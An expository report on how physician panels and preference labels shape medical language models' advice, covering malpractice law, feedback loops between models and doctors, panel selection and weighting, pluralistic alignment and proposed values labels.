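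Physicians still wrote the criteria and set the points. They also had to judge whether an answer had applied the evidence properly to the patient, and they agreed least on these criteria. Kappa for individual physicians ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 on whether the answer had cited the right evidence. These figures are rough because few answers cited it. The ten models tested showed a similar gap: they answered at least 97% of questions about guideline content correctly, but none earned half of the available points on realistic cases built from laboratory reports.

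Developers could stop asking panels to vote on facts such as doses, drug interactions and trial results. Guidelines and the studies behind them are better sources for these, if someone keeps them up to date and checks that they fit the user's country. Outcome data could be used to correct both physicians and guidelines about which treatments work, though so far mainly in hospitals, where the records exist.

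People still have to decide whether a piece of evidence fits an unusual patient, what an answer should mention first and how much each criterion should count. For the woman with the swollen calf, a guideline can list the signs of a clot, and good records could show how often women like her have one. If one in 20 did, sending all of them to hospital would mean 19 needless trips for each clot found. A developer has to decide before training starts whether that is too many, and a rubric that gives points for emergency care already reflects a decision about this.

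## What are the risks when one group's judgement becomes the standard of care?

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the swollen calf to rest at home, and a clot then reaches her lungs. If a doctor had given her that advice, a court would judge it against the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a clinician. Courts have let doctors set much of that standard, within limits. A developer's panel could come to set the standard for a language model's advice without those limits.

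### How courts decide what counts as good care

In most American accident cases, a defendant can't escape liability just by showing that everyone in the business does the same thing. Doctors were long an exception. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, describes the twentieth-century consensus that care was adequate if it matched what doctors customarily did. Its defenders argued that lay jurors couldn't assess medical practice and that doctors would put patients' interests ahead of their own. As recently as 2017, Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a decision saying that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

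Peters considers this far too trusting. One of his examples is radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. By his account, specialists were so sure of its benefits that they prevented trials for decades, while thousands of women had the worthless operation.

In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often guide American courts, approved a different definition. Under it, doctors must provide the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. A doctor can no longer defend a poor practice just by saying that many others share it. Peters, who advised the drafters, welcomes the change.

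The definition does not bind a state's courts until the state adopts it. Daniel Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice, according to the abstract of their article reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). In Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), Aaron says that a practice may be legitimate if 20% of doctors follow it, and that courts will rarely find a doctor liable for doing what every other doctor does.

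English law starts from Bolam (1957), which held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, even if other doctors would have done something else. In Bolitho (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge can reject the experts' opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis, for instance because they never weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected this to happen rarely.

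Since the Montgomery ruling of 2015, the medical profession no longer decides what doctors must tell patients about a treatment. Doctors must disclose its material risks and any reasonable alternatives. *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) explains that a risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor should be aware that it would matter to this particular patient.

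That left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In 2012 a 39-year-old man with chest pains died of a cardiac arrest the day after he left a Scottish hospital. His cardiologist hadn't mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of opinion supported her view that they weren't appropriate, because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis. In *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023), the UK Supreme Court found that she had not been negligent. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board [2023] UKSC 26* (2023) notes that the Bolam test, subject to the limit from Bolitho, determines whether an alternative is reasonable.

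In the court's example, ten treatments are possible, but a doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and responsible medical opinion supports her view. She must discuss those four with the patient but not the other six.

Under these rulings, the profession determines which treatments are reasonable and the patient chooses among them. A preference label can combine these two decisions. If two answers recommend different reasonable treatments, a panel that prefers one of them is making a choice that the law leaves to the patient.

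### What a panel's approval would prove

A developer might defend its model in court by saying that a panel of doctors approved the model's answers. How much this would help depends on what the court has to decide.

| Legal question | What the panel's approval could add |
|---|---|
| Would a responsible body of doctors support this advice? (Bolam) | Some evidence, if the members know the field and judged similar advice |
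| Does their opinion withstand logical analysis? (Bolitho) | Little without their reasons, which a preference label doesn't record |
| Did the patient hear about the risks and alternatives that mattered to her? (Montgomery) | Very little, because this depends on her and on what the model told her |
| Do similar providers regard this care as competent? (2024 restatement) | Some evidence, if the members work in similar circumstances |
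| Was the product defective? (product liability) | Perhaps evidence that the developer took care, which doesn't settle a strict-liability claim |

Even on the Bolam question, the panel would usually have approved sample answers or a rubric, not the answer this woman received. The choice of doctors for the panel would also matter, since Peters reports that physicians who review malpractice cases typically disagree with one another in 25% to 30% of cases.

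Courts developed most of these tests for clinicians, and a doctor who relies on a model is still a clinician. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on harm caused by AI. The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton point out, but it concludes that existing English law can deal with most such cases. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that Bolam still applies in medicine and that an NHS trust that uses AI has a duty of care to its patients that it can't delegate. A court would therefore ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have relied on the model as this doctor did, a question that a developer's panel never considered if it only compared answers.

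The law is much less settled when a patient consults a chatbot without a doctor. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds no established malpractice liability for harm caused by a language model's health information. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) suggests that American courts may turn to product liability and ask whether the system gave unsafe guidance that people would foreseeably rely on.

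A lawsuit filed in California in July 2026 may test this. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* summarises the unproven allegations of Scott Winters, a pastor who had used ChatGPT for guidance on chronic health problems. He alleges that it diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, drew up a recovery plan and assured him that symptoms including tenderness in his groin weren't serious. He also alleges that he then had a massive blood clot in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

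Winters's claims include defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without authorisation. Approval from OpenAI's physicians might help the company show it was careful, but it wouldn't authorise ChatGPT to practise medicine. In MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". If courts accept this, the company will find it harder to claim the deference they show doctors.

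### The race term in a kidney equation

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The estimate, called eGFR, helps determine who can receive or donate a kidney and which doses of many drugs are safe. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate according to whether the patient was Black.

The 2009 version of the eGFR equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, patients can generally start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose eGFR was 18 before the adjustment would have had 20.9 after it, so he couldn't have started accumulating time until his kidneys got worse.

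Yu and colleagues explain that the race term was meant to bring the estimate closer to directly measured kidney function. The equation's developers had therefore put accuracy first. That was a value judgement, because overestimating kidney function delays a transplant, while underestimating it can lead to an unnecessarily low dose of a drug. Most of the original data came from Black and White participants, but the equation was applied to everyone, with all other groups counted as "non-Black".

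In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the race term, saying it delayed transplants and treated race as a biological fact. A national task force then recommended a new equation, fitted without race, that was meant to balance accuracy and fairness.

The case shows how a professional consensus can build a value judgement into a calculation that clinicians then apply routinely for years. Yu and colleagues don't count how many patients it harmed, and studies found that changing the equation affects different outcomes in different ways. The case is also an imperfect guide to language models, because anyone could see the number 1.159 in the equation. A panel's preference for calm wording or early surgery is spread over billions of parameters, so critics would have to test the model to find it.

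### The same advice for millions of people

When doctors are divided on a question, training turns a narrow preference into a language model's nearly fixed answer, and a company gives that answer to everyone who asks. Some of those people follow it, although another reasonable option would have suited them better.

Suppose that each week one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users, or 23,000 people, asks a question on which doctors split 60–40. If each asked a randomly chosen doctor, about 9,200 would hear the minority view. If they asked a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, about 460 would. The difference measures lost variety rather than harm, since a patient gains nothing from hearing a minority view that doesn't suit her.

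The scale is documented, and so is the consistency of models' choices on test dilemmas, but harm to patients is conjecture. Chandak and colleagues warn of a "deployment monoculture" but didn't measure any effect on care. They point out that patients can hear other views by changing doctors, seeing a whole care team or getting a second opinion. Someone who asks the same chatbot twice will probably hear the same view.

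### When the model changes the doctors who grade it

A model may also change the clinicians whose judgements train its successors. Some doctors follow its advice. Their decisions enter medical records, and their idea of normal practice shifts. When a developer next collects labels or trains on records, it finds more support for the earlier model's advice.

Experimental evidence supports the first step. In two studies described earlier, primary care physicians shifted their plans and dermatologists shifted their diagnoses towards a program's recommendations after seeing them. In both cases the change was mostly an improvement, so following a model isn't in itself a fault.

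Fear of being sued could add to the pressure. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a lawsuit over chemotherapy that had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American adults, grouped by the dose the patient received.

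| | Standard dose given | Nonstandard dose given |
|---|---|---|
| AI had recommended that dose | 5.45 | 5.16 |
| AI had recommended the other dose | 5.03 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Among 248 German physicians who took the role of expert witnesses, agreement with the AI also raised ratings, but the effect of the dose could have been due to chance.

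The differences are small, and nobody deliberated as a jury would. The data are from 2023 and 2024 and concern a specialised hospital system rather than a chatbot. Still, a doctor who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow the model when she is unsure.

The law could add to this pressure as AI becomes more common. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reads the Taskforce's statement as confirming that a professional may be liable for failing to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* expects that doctors could be criticised for not using a validated tool once it is widely accepted and part of guidelines.

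The rest of the loop is conjecture, but a simple calculation shows how it could work. Suppose 60% of doctors favour treatment A and 40% favour B, and the model nearly always recommends A. Each time a new version of the model replaces the last, a fifth of the doctors who still favour B switch to A. By the sixth version, 87% favour A, and the chance that two randomly chosen doctors agree has risen from 52% to 77%.

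The developer sees its physicians agreeing more and could easily conclude that its labels have improved, even though nobody has learned anything new about either treatment. To notice the problem, it would have to collect some judgements from doctors who hadn't seen the model's advice, and such doctors may become hard to find.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice. The reason should not just be that the system gave it. These notes would help developers distinguish doctors who reached the same answer as the model independently from those who went along with it.

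### Losing a defensible minority practice

In the same example, support for treatment B falls from 40% to 16% by the fifth version of the model. Under English law, a doctor who still uses B can defend herself if a responsible body of colleagues supports her, even if they are a minority. American juries also tend to favor doctors in close cases. According to Peters, doctors win 70% to 80% of the jury trials that independent reviewers consider toss-ups. But this protection depends on finding experts who will testify for B, and eventually there will be none if younger doctors learn only A.

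Evidence about B would also become scarce. Suppose 1,000 patients have the condition and about 20% die with either treatment. If 400 receive B, the records can show the difference in death rates to within about 5 percentage points. If only 20 receive it, the margin of error is about 18 points, so B could be much better than A without anyone being able to tell.

In a documented case that involved no language models, specialists confident in radical mastectomy prevented the trials that would have proved them wrong. Whether models will drive out reasonable minority practices is still conjecture, and some of the practices they drive out will be ones that should be abandoned.

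The law leaves room for patients who want nonstandard care. The American Law Institute's *Torts* has a section on agreements to take a nonstandard approach, but a patient can only ask for such an agreement if she knows that another approach exists.

### Who picked the panel?

A company that pays for care could influence a model without telling it to save money, by recruiting physicians who already prefer to wait before operating. Each physician would give an honest opinion, and the company could truthfully say that practising doctors had trained the model.

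A small change in the panel's membership might be enough to reverse the model's usual recommendation. Suppose that 52 of 100 panel members prefer an answer recommending a certain operation to one recommending waiting. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the earlier formula predicts that the trained model will recommend the operation 69% of the time. If the company replaces five of those 52 members with people who prefer waiting, leaving 47 in favour of the operation, the predicted rate falls to 23%.

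Companies' financial motive to choose a panel of doctors who favour their interests is documented, and so are the differences between doctors that would let them do it. Harvard Magazine quotes Isaac Kohane's estimate that a 3% decrease in authorisation rates across the system "could redirect billions" of dollars. It also mentions a 2023 class action that accused UnitedHealthcare of using a flawed algorithm to deny claims, though that case concerns a program's decisions and not the choice of a panel. Peters cites studies in which cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommended them far more often than cardiologists who don't. A manufacturer of heart devices could therefore pick a favourable panel as easily as an insurer could, though it is conjecture that any company has done so.

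It is already documented that the major developers publish too little about their panels for patients to learn whose preferences shaped a model's answer. A doctor's patients don't know where her opinions come from either, and under the McCulloch ruling she needn't mention treatments she reasonably rules out. But they know who she is, can ask why she prefers one treatment, and can see someone trained elsewhere.

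### The case for more uniform advice

Differences between doctors often don't benefit patients. Peters cites research showing that medical practice varies widely and inexplicably from one community to the next. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests. A model that reminded every doctor about the tests would make care more uniform, and few people would object.

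Variation in care does not necessarily reflect what patients want. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment were the strongest predictor of regional differences in spending, ahead of patients' preferences and financial incentives. A patient who hears the minority view from her local doctor may be hearing it only because of where she lives.

These are good reasons to want models to agree about facts and about treatments that clearly work, but they are weaker where the right choice depends on the patient. If one hospital operates on nearly everyone with a certain condition and another on almost no one, a model that recommends surgery to every patient with that condition removes the variation but may leave many of them worse off. Peters quotes the physician David Eddy's warning that turning whatever practitioners currently do into the standard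 of care could enshrine an inappropriate practice.

Competition between models offers some protection. The 12 models that Chandak and colleagues tested had noticeably different priorities, and a hospital could show its doctors the advice of several. But most patients will probably ask only one model, and someone would have to choose which models the hospital uses, a choice the researchers also consider value-laden.

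Rival models may also become more alike. ClinAlign and ProMedical both relied on criteria that another company's model had drafted. If developers keep borrowing in this way, a second chatbot may give patients much the same opinion as the first.

### OpenAI's comparison of its model with physicians

The strongest claim for a single model's advice is that it is better than what patients would otherwise get. In the OpenAI comparison described earlier, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than other physicians' answers on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. OpenAI also reports that the model was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for context it needed.

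If that is right, a person gains something by getting the model's answer instead of an average physician's, even if the model always takes the same side where doctors disagree. Almost any panel would consider missing a warning sign a fault.

The objection is that OpenAI ran the whole process, choosing the conversations, the writers, the qualities to rate and the raters. For years, its physicians had been telling the company what a good answer should do, such as ask for context and advise people to seek care when necessary. The physicians who wrote the competing answers may never have seen those criteria, which would have given OpenAI's model an advantage.

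OpenAI's announcement also omits the size of the difference and whether the raters knew who had written each answer. With 1,000 ratings for the model and 1,000 for physicians, and individual ratings that typically vary by one point, a difference of a tenth of a point would be statistically reliable, but few patients would notice it.

The objection doesn't defeat the claim, because the best models also outscored clinicians in *ClinConsensus* and, in most areas, in the Kenyan study, where the raters didn't know who had written each answer. It seems fairly well established that physicians often prefer a good model's written answers to a colleague's.

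Whether patients do better as a result is much less clear. ArentFox Schiff describes an Oxford study in which chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full details. People who consulted the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. In a Mount Sinai evaluation, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't test this, because its raters judged answers rather than what people did after reading them.

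A higher average rating from physicians does not show whose priorities a model should have. Physicians could prefer its answers because they are clearer and more complete, yet disagree with its advice on whether to operate.

Under the 2024 restatement, the standard of care depends on what similar providers regard as competent. An expert witness might therefore still cite the result of OpenAI's comparison in court to argue that a competent doctor would have consulted the model. If courts accepted that argument, a doctor who didn't follow the model's advice would have to justify her decision against a standard that OpenAI's own panel had helped to set.

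## How should a panel be chosen, combined and disclosed?

A developer that wants a representative panel first has to decide whom the panel should represent. The panel could represent the clinicians whose work the model partly takes over, the people who ask the questions, or the patients the answers affect.

These can be three different groups. A care coordinator at an American clinic might ask a model which referral a patient needs, and the patient might never find out. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) based its test cases on notes that community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators wrote about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. A panel that mirrored American physicians would represent neither the people who wrote those notes nor the patients.

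Patients have the strongest claim to a say in answers that depend on values, because they live with the result. Expertise matters far more than representativeness when an answer depends on facts. It can be hard to get both expertise and representativeness in one panel. Suppose one doctor in 2,000 treats a rare blood disease. A random sample of 100 doctors would have a 95% chance of including none of them, so a representative panel would probably have no specialist to notice a wrong dose. Ten specialists would notice it, but they see the sickest patients, so they may misjudge how much treatment a mildly ill person would put up with.

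A developer can reduce the conflict by having specialists check the dose and people with the disease judge the trade-offs. In a single vote on the whole answer, either group could be outvoted on the part it knows best.

Clinicians on a panel also have less influence if someone else has already decided what they will be asked. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes an international exercise in 2025 to test AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows that Kenya ran any of the models. The paper distinguishes authority over content from authority over the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. Clinicians on a developer's panel may have authority only over content. A Kenyan nurse may see that an answer ignores the cost of the journey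 to hospital, but that observation won't affect training if the rating form covers only accuracy and tone.

### Reweighting a panel of 100

Suppose a developer recruits 80 clinicians from health system X and 20 from health system Y, but 70% of the model's users live in Y. The panel votes on an answer that suits X better than Y.

| | System X | System Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians on the panel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
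| Clinicians who approve | 56 (70%) | 6 (30%) | 62 (62%) |
| Share of the model's users | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Weight of each clinician | 0.375 | 3.5 | – |
| Weighted approvals | 21 | 21 | 42 (42%) |

Each weight is a system's share of the users divided by its share of the panel. Weighting lowers the panel's approval of the answer from 62% to 42%, which reverses the verdict. If the clinicians were choosing between this answer and another, the earlier formula, with β at 0.1 and even starting odds, predicts that the trained model would give this answer 99% of the time without weights and 4% of the time with them.

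The correction makes the result less certain. Each clinician from Y now counts as much as nine from X, so the verdict depends heavily on 20 people. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²) = 10,000 / 256.25 = 39

The weighted panel of 100 gives about as precise an estimate as 39 clinicians recruited in the right proportions. The margin of error around the 42% is roughly 15 percentage points, so true approval could be above half. If three more of the 20 clinicians from Y had approved, the weighted figure would have been 52.5%, and the verdict would have reversed again.

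Recruiting clinicians in the right proportions is better than correcting the proportions afterward with weights. A panel with 30 clinicians from X and 70 from Y would need no weights and would keep its full sample size of 100. A developer who weighted the original mix instead would need about 256 clinicians to get the same precision.

Weighting can't fix every problem. If nobody from Y had joined, there would be no votes to multiply. If the 20 who joined all trained abroad and speak fluent English, a weight of 3.5 amplifies their views, which may differ from those of Y's other doctors. The developer can correct only for characteristics it recorded. The weights in this example match the panel to the users' health systems, but they can't add patients' preferences because only clinicians voted.

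### Settling disagreements or keeping them

A developer can also have panel members vote, discuss their disagreements, and vote again. A physician who misread a decimal point will usually change her vote when a colleague points it out, while one who considers bleeding worse than her colleague does has less reason to. Comparing the two votes would therefore give some evidence about which disagreements were mistakes. HealthBench collected only one round of verdicts, so it can't provide this evidence.

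Junior panel members may defer to senior ones in a discussion. The Delphi method reduces this pressure by having people vote separately, see a summary of everyone's votes and then vote again. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, the STANDING Together project used four such rounds, with over 350 people from 58 countries, to write recommendations on documenting health data. A final in-person meeting followed the rounds.

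People may still shift their votes towards the middle because they have seen where it is, so the developer should keep the first-round votes too. A developer also could not hold four rounds of voting on each of OpenAI's 700,000 reviewed responses. The method is better suited to general rules, such as ClinAlign's 119 principles, because one decision about a rule affects thousands of answers.

A developer can store every label with a code for the person who gave it, which is simpler than merging the labels. If 60% preferred one answer and 40% the other, the developer can use the codes and some information about each person to see whether the 40% were mostly nurses, or mostly from one country.

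In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used such records to train a program that predicts how each person in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a new online comment. The user chooses the jury's makeup, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The program draws matching raters from the dataset and predicts their ratings, repeats this many times, and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

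Eighteen moderators of online communities used the program to choose juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members that the dataset gave by default, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The program's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard program trained on merged labels.

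These results don't show that the method would work in medicine. For a question about warfarin, a developer might choose a panel of four physicians, two pharmacists and six people with atrial fibrillation, and use the panel's predicted verdict as the reward. The 186 physicians in the HealthBench data gave an average of 327 verdicts each, which might be enough to model them individually. But a program given the full text of those cases couldn't predict where physicians would disagree, so it may be hard to predict which physicians would object to an answer.

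Jury learning has had mixed results on other data. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting individual ratings on five datasets, including the ratings of doctors' communication described earlier. The method was often among the second-best, but it did much worse on the largest dataset, which was about toxic comments.

A simulated jury can't make up for missing people either. If a developer gave clinicians from Y seven of the ten seats, the program would repeatedly fill those seats with predictions based on the same 20 people. The jury would still produce one verdict, which training can turn into a nearly fixed answer.

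### Three ways for a model to reflect disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, based on what the finished model should do when people disagree. For example, 60% of doctors might recommend an operation while 40% recommend waiting.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, so it would describe both the operation and waiting. The panel no longer has to choose one answer, but it still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. If the panel's standard is too lenient, a discredited treatment could appear beside a good one as if it were equally good. The model could state how much support each answer has, though Sorensen and colleagues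 note that the models of the time struggled to do this.

The VALUEPRISM models partly met this standard, since their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides. Chandak and colleagues gave those explanations an average score of 0.86 out of 1 for coverage. Coverage is a looser test than the original definition, because a model can pass it and still recommend only one treatment. Developers can train for the stricter version. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to combine their answers.

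**Steerable pluralism** means the model follows a stated view. If a patient says she would rather live with symptoms than risk surgery, the model advises her on that basis. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering and lists reward models fitted to one user's preferences as one method.

Basu's experiment suggests that models acknowledge a patient's stated wishes more readily than they act on them. The experiment gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each presented with 12 different statements of what the patient wanted and once with no statement. The models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time they were stated, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. When a statement clearly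 favored more or less aggressive treatment, Gemini 3 Pro's recommendation moved that way in 63% of trials and DeepSeek-R1's in all of them.

The models scored their own recommendations, and no clinician judged how far each one should have moved. A small shift isn't necessarily a fault, because a patient with chest discomfort may need the same test whatever she thinks about side effects. Basu also tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. The two that most improved the direction of shifts raised the share that were correct from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of eight statements to five.

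In the third form, distributional, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population would recommend an operation and 40% would recommend waiting, 60% of people who ask would be told to have the operation and 40% to wait. This is useful for simulating a survey but not for advising a patient. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that a common but harmful opinion would appear often. They also ask whose answers a general model like ChatGPT should match, which is the same problem as choosing whom a panel represents.

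For medical advice, the first two forms work best together. When a model doesn't know what the patient wants, it can set out the reasonable options, ask her which she prefers, and then follow her answer. The panel would mainly decide which options are reasonable and check that the model follows the patient's answer.

### A learned balance between patients and physicians

In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) let a program learn how much weight to give each group. They cite a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients and providers ranked six considerations. Patients ranked avoiding liver damage first, how the drug is taken second, and how often it is taken third. Providers ranked how and how often the drug is taken at the bottom, so an average of the two rankings would describe neither group well.

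PiPrO uses two descriptions of each case, one from the community's point of view and one from a physician's. A small network turns each description into a score, and a number called alpha sets the balance:

combined score = alpha × community score + (1 − alpha) × physician score

If the community score is +1 and the physician score is −1, lowering alpha from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the combined score from +0.2 to −0.2, and the answer from yes to no.

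All the evidence for PiPrO is simulated. Templin and colleagues generated 10,000 cases using the language model Llama 3.1, each with a known outcome, such as whether the patient takes her medication. The simulated community gave feedback on every case, with random errors. The simulated physicians gave feedback on only some cases and too often predicted that patients would take their medication. Alpha shifted towards the physicians when the community made more errors, and towards the community when the physicians became more biased.

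But alpha doesn't measure how much weight a group deserves. In a run without errors or bias on either side, it still rose almost to 1, which left the physicians with hardly any influence. This may have happened because the community commented on every case. When the researchers fixed alpha at different values, predictions were most accurate at about 0.4 to 0.6. The learned alpha tended to go to one extreme when only one group's feedback was poor.

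A more basic limitation is that every simulated case has a correct outcome, so whenever the two groups disagree, one is wrong. Real patients and physicians may disagree about how many bleeds it is worth risking to prevent a stroke, and no outcome can show who is right. Templin and colleagues say the next step is to collect data from real communities and providers.

### Cost, small groups and voting cycles

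**Cost** is the most obvious objection to broader panels. Another 632 hours of physicians' time would cost about $15,000 at ClinAlign's rate, or $95,000 at $150 an hour. That could be too much for a university laboratory, but it is a weak excuse for a company whose chatbot answers health questions from 230 million people a week. Recruiting physicians may be harder when there is no money to pay them. Chandak and colleagues asked each physician for about an hour of unpaid work, and report that this limited the size of their panel.

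Even a large panel runs short of people when a developer divides it into many groups. Ten countries, five specialties, three levels of seniority and two sexes make 300 combinations, more than the 260 physicians in OpenAI's network. Xu and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by having a language model rate texts as if it belonged to the missing group, and its ratings matched people's moderately well. But in the survey about consistency across languages, models answering as medical professionals gave quite different answers from real professionals. A developer that relies on simulated ratings may be adding the model's opinions and labelling them as the missing group's.

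**Voting cycles** are a problem from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Suppose three equal groups of clinicians rank three pieces of advice for the woman with the swollen calf:

- The first group prefers hospital now, then the local clinic tomorrow, then waiting at home.
- The second prefers the clinic, then waiting, then hospital, because the journey to hospital would cost her so much.
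- The third prefers waiting, then hospital, then the clinic, because the clinic has no scanner.

Two thirds of the panel prefer hospital to the clinic, two thirds prefer the clinic to waiting, and two thirds prefer waiting to hospital, so whichever option the developer chooses, a majority would prefer another.

A reward model can't represent this cycle, because it gives each answer a single score. If the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the three answers get equal scores, which no longer show what the majority preferred in each pair. If the developer collects only the comparisons of hospital with clinic and clinic with waiting, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 80% of clinicians would prefer hospital to waiting, when only a third would. The model's advice then depends on which pairs the developer happened to ask about.

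The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Choosing a rule therefore involves a choice of values, so a developer should say which rule it used. The theorem doesn't show that cycles are common or that all rules are equally bad.

The problem with steering is that a model that follows its user's values will sometimes do harm. A teenager with an eating disorder may say that being thin matters more to her than being healthy. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out some views, and that deciding which ones can be subjective or arbitrary. People other than the user may also steer the model. An insurer could instruct its chatbot to favour cheaper treatment before the patient starts a conversation.

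### Measuring values and putting them on a label

Developers need to know a community's values before they can weight a panel or steer a model towards them. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international project to collect this information, and uses triage, the decision about who gets care first, to show why it is needed. A major part of the project would record what professionals and lay people decide in many clinical situations, and what they think they ought to decide. These can differ, as when a doctor sees well-insured patients first because her hospital expects it, but believes the sickest should come first.

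According to Harvard Magazine, the project's aims include comparing models' decisions with those made in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and finding out whether the models can adapt to local values. VALUEPRISM, which Kohane co-wrote, shows how one might measure such differences, but its 25 US-based physicians are far too few to represent the variety the project is meant to record.

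Kohane also led a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI* proposing labels called "Values In the Model", according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. Like a food nutrition label, the label would show clinicians and patients what a model contains, such as a tendency towards more or less treatment. It would separate values about money and resources from values about the individual patient. The developer would supply some of the information, and the rest would come from testing the model on cases where values conflict.

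The proposal came out of RAISE, a project on responsible AI in health care. NEJM AI helped host the project's 2025 conference (HMS Center for Bioethics, 2025), so the journal isn't a neutral party. Attendees included patient advocates.

Basu offers the first data for such a label. When the patient had stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 3.5 out of 5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case, so Basu concludes that labels need separate figures for each field of medicine. That may be right, but there was only one case from each field, so the difference could equally be due to the individual patients.

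A label also needs an organisation to run it, and Basu reports that its proposers found no existing one with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The label would need a date and a version number too, because a new version of a model can give different recommendations, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on six of the VALUEPRISM dilemmas.

Information about a model's behaviour doesn't replace information about its panel. A label might show that a model leans towards surgery, but a patient still wouldn't know whether surgeons had trained it. Models with different priorities can also produce similar results. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended reasoning.

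### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD-LLM is a 2025 reporting checklist for studies of language models. *The performance of large language models in dentomaxillofacial radiology* adapted it to check, among other things, whether studies clearly described the data used to develop or test a model. The reviewers also assessed the reference standard, the answers that a study treats as correct.

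Published studies often disclose too little. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviewed 23 studies and found that details of the data were frequently incomplete. Studies more often report who labelled the data. Of the 33 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* that compared models with human labels, 22 used clinicians as labellers, ten used trained non-experts such as medical students, and only one gave no details. But reweighting a panel requires knowing more than the labellers' professions.

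*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which call for more open reporting of a dataset's limitations and biases. Preference labels are also a dataset, so a developer could report on the clinicians who made them to the same standard. No company is required to follow either set of guidelines when it announces a product.

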